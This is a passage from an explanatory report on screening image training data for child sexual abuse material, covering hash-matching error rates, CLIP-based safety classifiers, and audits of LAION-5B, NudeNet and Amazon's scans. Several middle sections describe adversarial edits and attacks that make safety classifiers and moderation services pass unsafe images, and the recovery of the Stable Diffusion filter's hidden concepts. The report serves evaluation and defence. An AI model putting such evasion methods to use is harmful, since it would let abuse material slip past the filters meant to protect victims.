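Steinebach made his own copies by recompressing or resizing pictures, so he knew which ones should match. For 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, PhotoDNA recognised about 98.7% of the copies at a threshold of 150 and 99.6% at 175. His results for 40,000 more varied pictures work out at about 98.3% and 99.2%. A filter would miss 13 to 17 of every 1,000 such copies at the lower threshold and 4 to 9 at the higher one.

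That is much better than a miss rate of 24.1%, but one program made these clean copies in a single step. A picture that has passed through several websites may have changed more. The miss rate for copies on the web probably lies between the two studies' rates, and closer to Steinebach's for copies that a site has only resized.

Steinebach found no false matches at thresholds up to 200, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 32 at 175. Steinebach's tests were small enough to explain the difference. He compared all 2,000 cheerleader pictures with one another, for about 2 million pairs, and 600 random pictures with a collection of 160,000, for another 96 million. At the rate measured on faces, 98 million comparisons would produce an average of 0.15 false matches at a threshold of 175, so finding none was the most likely result. Steinebach called his experiments minimal compared with practical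 use and warned that scanning billions of images might require a lower threshold.

### The "1 in 50 billion" claim

Public discussion of PhotoDNA often relies on a far more reassuring estimate from Hany Farid, who developed the system with Microsoft. His written testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), put the expected error rate at approximately 1 in 50 billion. He did not explain how he arrived at this figure or whether the rate was per picture or per comparison.

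The figure of one error in 50 billion images is older than PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote it from a 2008 set of requirements, where it was the highest misclassification rate allowed for a detection system. In SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), the interviewer listed it among the early criteria, and Farid agreed that the technology of the time could not have met any of them. He seems to have been talking about recognising new abuse images, which is harder than finding copies.

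By 2023, the European Commission was describing an error rate of 1 in 50 billion as an estimate "based on testing". Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats that the rate is as low as this for some tools, and cites Farid's testimony in its footnotes. Microsoft may have unpublished tests that support the number, but nobody outside the company can check them.

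Whether the new measurements refute the claim depends on the claim's unit. If it means one error per 50 billion comparisons, the result at a threshold of 150 is compatible with the claim. That test found one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, and a function with a true error rate of 1 in 50 billion would produce at least one false match in a test of that size about a third of the time. At a threshold of 175, the measured rate is 1 in 640 million, nearly 80 times the claimed rate.

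The wording of the 2008 claim suggests one error per 50 billion pictures. If so, the claim looks untenable for faces, because a filter compares each picture with every entry on its list. With a million entries, an error rate of 1 in 20.5 billion comparisons becomes about 1 in 20,500 pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true error rate is many orders of magnitude higher than claimed, which is fair only if the claim is about pictures rather than comparisons.

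Other very low figures have similar problems. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, has claimed that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is below 1 in a trillion. Steinebach, who reports the claim, suspects that it mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions. Apple also promised a rate below 1 in a trillion, but that was for wrongly flagging an account, and it expected to require 30 matching pictures before anyone looked at one. For a single picture, it assumed an error rate of 1 in a million for planning purposes.

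### Five billion images and a million hashes

As an illustration, suppose a developer compares 5 billion images with a list of 1 million PhotoDNA hashes. The list size is assumed but plausible, since Farid reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's annual report for 2021 that the foundation alone had more than a million unique image hashes.

The scan makes 5 quadrillion comparisons (5 billion × 1 million). At one false match per 20.5 billion comparisons, it would produce about 244,000 false matches. At the rate for a threshold of 175, it would produce about 7.8 million.

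The first estimate is very rough because it rests on a single false match. Even if the comparisons were fully independent, that one match would be consistent with anywhere from about 6,000 to 1.4 million false matches in a scan of this size.

A dataset builder who deleted every flagged image would lose little of the collection, 0.005% if 244,000 images were flagged and 0.16% if 7.8 million were. But checking them at one minute per image would take one reviewer about two working years for 244,000 images and about 65 for 7.8 million.

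Without that check, the number of matches is a poor measure of how much illegal material the collection contains. If 5,000 of the 5 billion images were copies of listed pictures and the filter found them all, they would make up only 2% of the matches at the lower threshold.

The scan also shows how strict a filter must be at this scale. For the related task of looking up a picture's origin in a registry of fingerprints, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service with millions of entries needs a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million comparisons or lower. In the illustration, that rate would produce 500 million false matches, so the developer would need a far lower one.

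Stricter matching, however, misses more copies. Even at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, the best copy detectors that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, neural networks trained for the task, recognised only 75.5% of altered pictures. The best method with a permissive licence recognised 65.0%. Their tests covered a wider range of changes than Steinebach's, which partly explains the lower figures.

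### From faces to the mixed web

The false-match rate measured on faces is probably higher than the rate for mixed web images. In the tests of PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175, faces produced 32 false matches and pictures without people produced none in the same number of comparisons. That difference is too large to be chance and suggests that the rate for pictures without people is at most about a tenth of the rate for faces.

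There is better evidence for NeuralHash. *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a blog post from the computer-vision company Roboflow, describes a search for exact collisions among 1.43 million varied pictures from ImageNet. Most of the 595 collisions between non-identical files were correct matches, such as resized or watermarked copies. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail with a ski, and a hatchet with a nematode worm. The post reports "2 trillion" comparisons, but it counts each pair twice, so the actual number is about 1 trillion.

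| Source | Function and rule | Pictures | Comparisons | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | Faces | 20.5 billion | 1 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | Faces | 20.5 billion | 32 |
| Steinebach | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | Cheerleaders and varied scenes | 98 million | 0 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | NeuralHash, exact match | Faces | 20.5 billion | 12 |
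| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | NeuralHash, exact match | No people | 20.5 billion | 0 |
| Roboflow | NeuralHash, exact match | ImageNet | 1 trillion | 2 |

False matches under NeuralHash were thus about 300 times rarer on ImageNet than on faces. If PhotoDNA showed the same difference, the 244,000 false matches in the illustration would fall to about 800. No published test of PhotoDNA on mixed images is large enough to confirm this.

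Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million ordinary photographs with the hashes of NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, which one might expect to resemble the listed material more closely. Apple did not state the length of the list, so its result does not give a false-match rate per comparison.

Pictures with plain backgrounds can also cause false matches, as in both of Roboflow's false pairs. *MONET* (2026) describes a large public training set for image generators. Its developers used the 64-bit pHash to remove about 21.6 million duplicates. At a distance of a single bit, pHash had grouped a pill icon with a shoe and a memory card, all centred on white. The developers used an embedding model for a second round of duplicate removal, partly to avoid such mistakes. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues,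 near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. The web has many product photographs, so these errors are a problem for duplicate removal. They should matter less for matching against lists of abuse images, which rarely resemble product photographs. Web pictures of people are more likely to match those lists by accident.

Reports from platforms also suggest that the face rate is too high for general use. According to the European Commission, human reviewers at Google rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its hash matching flagged in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) in 2024. These are shares of flagged items, not of everything scanned. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat a similar figure from Meta, 0.12%, as consistent with their own estimates, but their estimates are shares of all the pictures in a collection, so the comparison does not support them.

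Microsoft reported scanning 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying just over 26,000 as CSAM. If its list held a million hashes and false matches occurred at the face rate for a threshold of 150, that scan would have produced about 470,000 false matches, or 18 for every item identified. Microsoft has not published how many matches its reviewers rejected, but that ratio would differ greatly from Google's experience.

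Part of the difference may come from cryptographic hashes, which platforms also use and which hardly ever match by accident. The rest would mean either that false matches are much rarer on everyday pictures than on faces, or that platforms set their thresholds well below 150. If the thresholds are that low, anyone who copies them to filter training data could miss even slightly altered images. In Steinebach's cheerleader test, lowering the threshold to 100 meant that PhotoDNA missed nearly 10% of copies that had only been recompressed or resized.

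## Laboratory tests of embedding-based safety classifiers

A hash list matches only pictures that someone has already listed, and it may miss altered copies of them. The safety classifier is the next check on a picture's content, and the only one for an abuse image that no analyst has seen.

### Three designs

LAION's classifier is the best documented. Schuhmann and colleagues began with a conventional image classifier that did not use CLIP. On 5,000 hand-checked test images, it caught 96.45% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. They then switched to a small neural network on top of CLIP, so these error rates do not describe the classifier LAION later used.

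To train the new version, they searched an older LAION dataset for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to keywords for five categories: neutral pictures, drawings and three kinds of sexual content. CLIP therefore both supplied the embeddings and helped choose the training examples, so the classifier may have inherited CLIP's blind spots. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in LAION's datasets, cites LAION's own test, in which the CLIP version was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 images. The study also found that filtering by this classifier's score leaves hateful captions in the data, because the classifier examines only the picture.

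People who use LAION's scores choose their own cut-off. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), on fast image generators, describes a training set limited to images that scored below 0.2, a cut-off that kept over 90% of the collection. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) counted an image as unsafe only above 0.7 in its comparison of classifiers, so an image that scored 0.5 would not count as unsafe there but would be excluded from the first paper's training set.

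The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion has no trained head. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of embeddings, each of which encodes a short text describing a forbidden concept. If *e* is the picture's embedding, *c*ᵢ is the embedding of concept *i* and *t*ᵢ is that concept's threshold, the filter flags the picture when

cos(*e*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for at least one *i*.

The developers of Stable Diffusion's safety filter published its concept embeddings but not the texts behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the 17 texts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 described sexual content, and none covered violence or gore. Three further concepts stood for depictions of children. When a picture came close to one of these, the filter lowered the thresholds for the other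 17, which made it stricter about sexual pictures of children but not violent ones.

Rando and colleagues also found harmless pictures that the filter rejected. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the texts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. They had built it to check the generator's output, but it can score any picture. Such a filter needs no training collection of forbidden images, which is an advantage when possessing them is a crime.

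The newest design uses a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. The developer describes the forbidden categories in the question and converts the answer into a verdict. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked each model three differently worded questions and took the majority verdict. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on their combined measure of precision and recall, depending on the question's wording.

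This design used to be too expensive for web-scale data. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, checking the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million and taken more than 550 years without parallel processing. Smaller open models have since made the approach practical for millions of images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used one such model, LlavaGuard, to label 7.94 million images on four graphics processors.

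Developers can also combine classifiers. *MONET* ran two open detectors and one of its own on its candidate images and deleted any image that at least one of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million images, in addition to 1.29 million that were missing from LAION's cleaned release.

### The LAION classifier under attack

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant test of a training-data filter in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They attacked the LAION classifier itself, using test sets of 1,000 images from a public collection, with everyday pictures as the safe class and pornography as the unsafe class. The white-box attacker had access to the whole classifier. The grey-box attacker had access to the CLIP encoder, which turns pictures into embeddings, but knew nothing about the head that classifies those embeddings.

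| Share classified correctly | Unaltered | Grey-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 99.6% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Safe images | 98.2% | 13.1% | 0% |

Under the grey-box attack, the classifier missed 71.8% of unsafe images, up from 0.4%. The white-box results are the realistic ones for LAION, because OpenAI has released the encoder and LAION has released the head.

The second row shows that an attacker can also make harmless pictures look unsafe to the filter, which then deletes them. As with forced collisions, this affects only the attacker's own copies.

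The grey-box attack works so well because the head receives only the picture's embedding. If *f* is the encoder and *g* is the head, the score of a picture *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). In the earlier example, a head turned the chair's embedding (2, 1, 2) into a score of 0.73. Any other picture with that embedding would also score 0.73, whatever it showed. A different head might produce a different score, but it would be the same for both pictures.

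Keeping the head secret therefore hides the boundary between safe and unsafe embeddings, but not how a change to the picture moves its embedding. In this test, secrecy made a difference of about 28 percentage points between the two attacks on unsafe images. A company that trains a private classifier on public CLIP embeddings can expect roughly this kind of protection, though the exact figure would vary with the head.

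An attacker who has the encoder can do all the work on their own computer without querying the filter, so the lack of feedback from a training pipeline offers little protection. PDQ has the same weakness, but developers need it to use existing hash lists, and they have no comparable need for a public version of CLIP.

Keeping the encoder private would deny attackers a copy of it, but some attacks would probably still succeed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that attacks prepared on public CLIP models also worked on six closed vision-language models, with success rates of 22% to 100%. Those models answer users' questions rather than filter datasets, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often attacks would succeed against a private filter.

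### What a test with small changes leaves out

Croce and colleagues allowed only small changes to each pixel, so the altered pictures looked much like the originals. Researchers often set such a bound because it makes results comparable and ensures the content stays the same. But as with hash evasion, a real attacker could accept visible damage. The 28.2% figure is therefore probably too high for a grey-box attacker willing to make larger changes.

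Other omissions make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The altered pictures went straight to the classifier, whereas a website might first resize or recompress them, which small alterations may not survive. The test also did not include a hash list. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes by design, so a list that included the original might still catch a copy that had fooled the classifier. A hash list would not help with new material, which is not yet on any list.

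The unsafe test images showed adult pornography. LAION trained its classifier on similar material, which may explain its very high score on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues did not measure how many abuse images the classifier catches, with or without an attack. They found that a CLIP encoder trained to resist such attacks withstood them considerably better.

### UnsafeBench and the trouble with averages

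In 2024, Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models. To collect test images, they searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, with 158 keywords for unsafe content, and labelled the results by hand. This gave them about 10,000 usable images in 11 categories, including sexual content, violence, hate and spam.

Even before any attack, the five classifiers differed in the content they covered. The LAION classifier, the Stable Diffusion filter and NudeNet, a nudity detector that does not use CLIP, mainly covered sexual content. Q16, which compares CLIP embeddings with two learned descriptions of good and bad images, covered nine categories but not sexual content. MultiHeaded has separate heads on CLIP for several kinds of content.

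Qu and colleagues scored the classifiers with the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the classifiers that covered each category, F1 scores were a little under 0.8 for sexual and shocking content, but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. For comparison, a filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 has an F1 of 0.79.

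Poor detection of hateful images matters little to a developer mainly worried about child abuse material, but even on sexual content, the LAION classifier scored only 0.78 on web images and 0.68 on AI-generated ones. These results are much weaker than the 99.6% in the later test by Croce and colleagues, probably because of the choice of images. Every image in *UnsafeBench*, including the safe ones, came from a search for unsafe content, so many were borderline, and the people who labelled them agreed only moderately. The lower score on AI-generated images is a separate weakness, since LAION trained the classifier on web images from 2022 or earlier, when few were AI-generated.

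Qu and colleagues tested robustness on three samples of 500 images that each classifier had judged correctly. They altered the images within a tight limit, using random noise and three white-box attacks, and averaged the four results. On LAION images, robust accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 for the conventional classifiers and from 0.56 to 0.73 for the two open vision-language models. The researchers could not attack GPT-4V this way because its internals are secret.

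These averages make all the classifiers look more robust than they are, because they include random noise, which is not an attack and rarely changed how an image was classified. A classifier that withstood the noise but failed completely under all three attacks would still average 0.25, so NudeNet's 0.30 is close to total failure. The table adds an average over the three attacks alone and the result of the most effective attack on each classifier.

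| Classifier | Design | Published average | Average without noise | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION classifier | Trained head on CLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| MultiHeaded | Trained heads on CLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Q16 | Learned descriptions in CLIP | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Fixed concepts in CLIP | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| NudeNet | Separate image network | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
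| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last column is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Its result for the LAION classifier agrees with the white-box result that Croce and colleagues obtained independently. Qu and colleagues allowed even smaller changes to the pictures than Croce and colleagues did.

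The vision-language models resisted the attacks better, but it is hard to tell how much of this was because the models were more robust and how much was because the attacks were weaker. An attack on an ordinary classifier only has to change one score, while an attack on these models has to change a written answer, so Qu and colleagues had to adapt their methods. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues later succeeded against newer closed models, which suggests that at least some of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

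### Commercial moderation services

Platforms can rent a classifier instead of running their own. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (July 2026) sent about 600,000 queries to three such services, run by Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They had black-box access and used simple edits that ordinary image software can make at almost no cost, without tailoring them to any of the services.

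The comparison of providers used 1,000 pornographic images. Each service flagged between 91% and 99% of them unaltered, and only those flagged images counted in the attack. Some of the edits were fixed, with no strength to adjust. Depending on the edit, they changed the verdict from unsafe to safe for:

- 1.8% to 44% of the images that Amazon had flagged
- 0.8% to 6.3% of those that Google had flagged
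- 1.3% to 8.1% of those that OpenAI had flagged

Edits with adjustable strength had a larger effect. One of them, held to a moderate limit on how much it could change the picture, reversed between 30% and 46% of the verdicts, depending on the provider.

The gap between Amazon and the others may partly reflect how the researchers defined a flag. Amazon and Google return categories with a score or a likelihood, so Alecci and colleagues had to decide which results to count. They accepted any label from Amazon but only the two highest likelihood levels from Google, and different rules would have changed the rates.

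They tested OpenAI's service on more kinds of content because it is free. The same fixed edits reversed 16% to 35% of its classifications of sexual, violent and self-harm images from *UnsafeBench* and 14% to 21% for a collection of hateful memes, compared with 1.3% to 8.1% for pornography. A plausible explanation is that explicit pornography lies far from the service's decision boundary, while many of the other images were already close to it.

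### From moderation to training data

The tests by Croce and colleagues and the LAION row in the *UnsafeBench* table cover a filter that developers have used on training data. The commercial services and the Stable Diffusion filter are user-facing. Their exact failure rates do not apply to training-data filters, because a different classifier with a different cut-off would fail on different pictures. Alecci and colleagues did not test LAION's classifier, and Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models to show how similar they are to LAION's.

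Dataset builders can also set a much stricter cut-off than platforms, because they lose little by deleting harmless pictures. For instance, someone cleaning a dataset with Google's service could remove every picture rated above its lowest likelihood level. This would probably catch some of the edited pictures that passed in the tests, though no published figure shows how many. A white-box attacker could also edit pictures to pass the stricter cut-off.

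The finding most applicable to training-data filters is that fixed edits can evade a classifier. These edits require no feedback, so they can work even though a training pipeline gives attackers none. Many pictures on the web have already been edited in these ways for innocent reasons, so some of the failures Alecci and colleagues measured will also occur in an ordinary crawl. For dataset builders, the failure rates are therefore as relevant to everyday misses as to attacks.

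The harm from a single failure carries over least from platforms to training sets. A missed picture on a platform may reach many viewers within hours, but in a training set it is one of millions or billions and may have a negligible effect on the model. Abuse material is the exception, because a developer may not lawfully hold even one such picture.

### Four judges and 1.5 million photographs

All of these success rates depend on someone's judgment of which pictures are unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues tested how far classifiers agree on this by running four of them on 1,500,143 real web photographs from *MONET*. Three of the classifiers are vision-language models, and the fourth is the Stable Diffusion filter.

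| Judge | Share of photographs flagged |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.38% |
| At least one of the four | 6.1% |

The four judges mostly flagged different pictures, as the last row shows, even though three of their rates are nearly the same. If no picture had received more than one flag, the share flagged by at least one judge would have been 6.57%, the sum of the four rates. The actual share was 6.1%, or 91,466 photographs, so at most about 8% of the flagged pictures had a flag from more than one judge. Four judges picking photographs at random, at these same rates, would together have flagged 6.4%.

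Friedrich and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that the judges agree much more closely on real photographs than on AI-generated ones. That is also correct, because all four passed 93.9% of the photographs, while the share flagged among the paper's 7.94 million AI-generated images ranged from 1.2% for LlavaGuard to 12.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, the judges agree well only on images that are clearly safe.

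The judges disagree partly because they define unsafe content differently. The Stable Diffusion filter covers only sexual content, while LlavaGuard's nine categories include weapons, cruelty to animals and disasters. The source of the photographs also matters, because *MONET*'s developers had already deleted everything that any of their three detectors flagged, and none of these 1.5 million pictures has a *MONET* safety score above 0.5. This filtering removed the most obvious cases, on which the judges would have been most likely to agree. The overlap would probably be larger on an unfiltered crawl.

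Even so, a developer who had chosen LlavaGuard would have deleted about 14,000 of these photographs, and one who required all four judges to approve would have deleted more than 91,000. Nobody checked the photographs by hand to establish which were unsafe, so neither number is an error rate. Attack studies are also hard to compare because they took their labels from different sources. Croce and colleagues used the labels of a public pornography collection, Qu and colleagues used their own, and Alecci and colleagues used each service's classification of the unaltered picture. A robust accuracy of 28% under one set of labels may therefore not be better than 20% under another.

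The law defines child sexual abuse material, and that definition does not depend on the developer's choice of classifier. Friedrich and colleagues stress that their categories are operational, not legal, and that they could not lawfully have tested such images. The four judges' rates do not measure how closely any of them follows the legal definition.

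## What scans of real training sets have found

Few people can legally view suspected abuse images, so only a handful of public reports describe how filters performed on real training data. The two most detailed concern LAION-5B, a public dataset that outsiders could search, and the data Amazon collected for its models in 2025, which only Amazon could search.

### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION originally deleted pictures that CLIP matched to a list of forbidden keywords, and kept the rest with safety scores. In 2021, a LAION engineer told a researcher who had asked about illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

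Two years later, an outsider reported suspicious entries to David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. PhotoDNA matched none of them, but the tip led to a systematic search. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes that search as a combination of four methods.

The first method was perceptual hashing. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained that the team sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service instead of downloading the pictures. The service fetched each picture and compared it with lists of known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images, then checked the matches. The service accepted about five queries a second by default. Checking all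 5.85 billion links at that rate would have taken 37 years, so the team started with the pictures that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe.

Nearest-neighbour search found some of the images this shortcut missed. For each confirmed match, the team looked up the pictures with the most similar CLIP embeddings, whatever their safety scores, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset. The first search produced 27 matches. Their neighbours added 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. The 88 entries showed 43 different images, some up to eight times.

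The neighbours produced three times as many matches as the search that led to them. CLIP had not matched these pictures to LAION's keywords, but it still rated them as similar to a picture that an analyst had already identified.

The team could find pictures that were no longer online by comparing LAION's stored cryptographic hashes with a list from NCMEC. PhotoDNA works only on the picture itself, so it could not be used for dead links, which were about 30% of those the team checked.

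The fourth method was a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting child abuse material. The team ran it on images PhotoDNA had not matched and sent the most suspicious ones to the Canadian Centre. The classifier was the only method designed to recognise abuse images that were not on any list.

The four methods produced a combined 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The other 2,218 may include true positives that nobody could confirm, for example because the link to the picture had died. According to the report, as quoted by 404 Media, the total is a significant undercount. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone might add 30% to 50%, and that his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

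Most of the abuse images had unsafe scores above 90%. Deleting every image with a high score would have removed them, along with a great deal of legal pornography. The finding is partly circular, since the team had looked for abuse images among the high scores first. However, LAION later compared its whole dataset with hash lists and found the same concentration at high scores. LAION's classifier had therefore scored most of the listed images as unsafe, but they stayed in the dataset because it had not been set to delete them.

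### What two sets of hashes reveal about each other

LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset shortly before the report was published and defended its original filters as rigorous. It released the cleaned version in August 2024, after comparing its stored hashes with the lists described earlier and removing 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million.

LAION breaks this number down by source:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
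|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the 2,236 links LAION removed, presumably because some links matched hashes from more than one source. If so, at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched Thiel's hashes but none of the 16.2 million entries from the two child-protection bodies.

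The likely reason is that those entries were cryptographic hashes. Thiel's team had also used PhotoDNA and a classifier, so it could identify resized copies and unlisted images. But the team missed 522 of the links, which matched only the child-protection bodies' lists.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of the total number of suspected links in the dataset, including those both sources missed. Thiel's hashes matched about 625 of the 1,147 links that the other lists matched, or 54%. If they also matched 54% of all suspected links, the total would be 1,714 / 0.54, or roughly 3,100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

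The method works only if the two sources are independent, and these were not, because Thiel relied on the Canadian Centre to check his matches. This dependence increases the overlap between them, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of image that neither source could have recognised.

LAION calls its count of 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse images that its partners knew of, since many of the links were probably dead. It says the number refutes claims of "many thousands". The bound is fair for exact copies of listed files, but it does not cover resized copies or new images, so it cannot refute a claim about the whole dataset. Thiel did not think the true number was massively larger than the one he had found.

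The classifier threshold matters more than the hash lists for images that no analyst has listed. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B drops about 176 million images by classifier score alone, including any unlisted abuse images with high scores. Nobody has published an estimate of how many unlisted abuse images this removed. LAION concludes that current filters are not reliable enough without hash lists from expert organisations.

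### Smaller datasets

CommonPool, another public collection of web images, had already been through a filter based on LAION's classifier when researchers sampled it for a new set of captioned images. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) reports that they ran the sampled images through PhotoDNA and removed all 92 matches. Some of those may have been false matches, but the result again suggests that a classifier alone lets known abuse images through.

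After applying its other filters, *MONET* used nearest-neighbour search as a final check. It took a small set of unsafe pictures, inspected their 100 nearest neighbours in the dataset and found nothing harmful. That is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only a tiny part of the 118.6 million pictures that remained.

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors, had the worst contamination relative to its size. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims the centre could identify or already knew of. The centre used image matching and manual review but did not search for abuse material that was new to it.

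That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links removed from LAION-5B. The comparison is loose because the centre counted a broader category of material. The rates probably differ mainly because NudeNet's creators deliberately collected sexual images, partly from pornography sites, while LAION's crawl consisted mostly of ordinary web pictures.

Researchers had used the NudeNet dataset to train filters for unsafe images, but nobody had properly screened it in the six years since it became available for download in June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, or used it or a classifier trained on it. The problem came to light only when a mobile app developer uploaded the dataset to Google Drive and Google suspended his accounts, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

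### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon is the only large developer to have published both the number of items its scan flagged and the number that reviewers confirmed. In 2025, the company checked billions of items from the public web against hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before using them for training. The scan flagged 1,098,047 images and videos, according to the company's letter to Senator Charles Grassley (Amazon, 2026). Amazon removed them all, and human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and rejected the other 1,093,671, or 99.60%.

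precision = 4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

Only about one in 250 flagged items was material the filter was meant to catch. The high rate of false positives was partly deliberate. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had chosen an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything and expected a high percentage of false positives, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

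Amazon's number of false alarms is unsurprising for a scan of this size. In the earlier illustration, comparing 5 billion images with a million PhotoDNA hashes gave 244,000 false matches at a threshold of 150 and 7.8 million at 175. Amazon's total lies between the two. This comparison is only suggestive, because Amazon has not disclosed its hash function, its threshold or the length of its list.

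For the training set, the false alarms did almost no damage. If Amazon scanned 5 billion items, it lost 0.02% of them.

Amazon's reviewers looked only at flagged items, so nobody knows how many abuse images the scan missed. Its precision would be 0.4% whether it missed 44 abuse images (99% recall) or 39,384 (10% recall).

Checking a random sample of the unflagged items would hardly help. If one in a million were an abuse image, reviewers would have to look at 3 million items for a 95% chance of finding one. A better test would be to run altered copies of listed images through the filter and count how many it caught, though this would not cover unlisted images. Only organisations that may lawfully hold the listed images could supply the copies.

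### The cost to the reporting centre

Amazon reported every flagged item to NCMEC without prior human review. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports related to generative AI that year, including more than 1.1 million from Amazon's AI division. In 2024, NCMEC received 67,000 such reports from all sources.

NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, that the reports also contained neither the file nor its hash. It told Grassley that law enforcement could not act on any of them (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that many were false positives.

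Amazon has since retracted the 1,093,671 false reports and given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images. It says it improved its detection pipeline in 2026 and substantially reduced the false positive rate, but it does not give the new rate or say whether the additional filtering also discards some real abuse images, which would lower recall. NCMEC has confirmed that Amazon's reports improved. In a later letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, NCMEC says that reports improved from all the companies Grassley had questioned.

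Amazon could have avoided sending NCMEC false reports by keeping its loose threshold for deletion but reporting only what a reviewer had confirmed. At a minute per item, one person could have reviewed everything it flagged in about nine working years, which is manageable for a company of that size.

### How the reports became "AI-generated" images

For half a year, much of the press and public believed that these reports were about AI-generated images. The confusion came from NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for users' attempts to create them, and for real photographs found in training data.

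In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and later told Bloomberg that none involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculates that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports therefore had nothing to do with AI-generated images. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping abuse material out of AI models had already repeated the error of linking the full total to AI-generated images.

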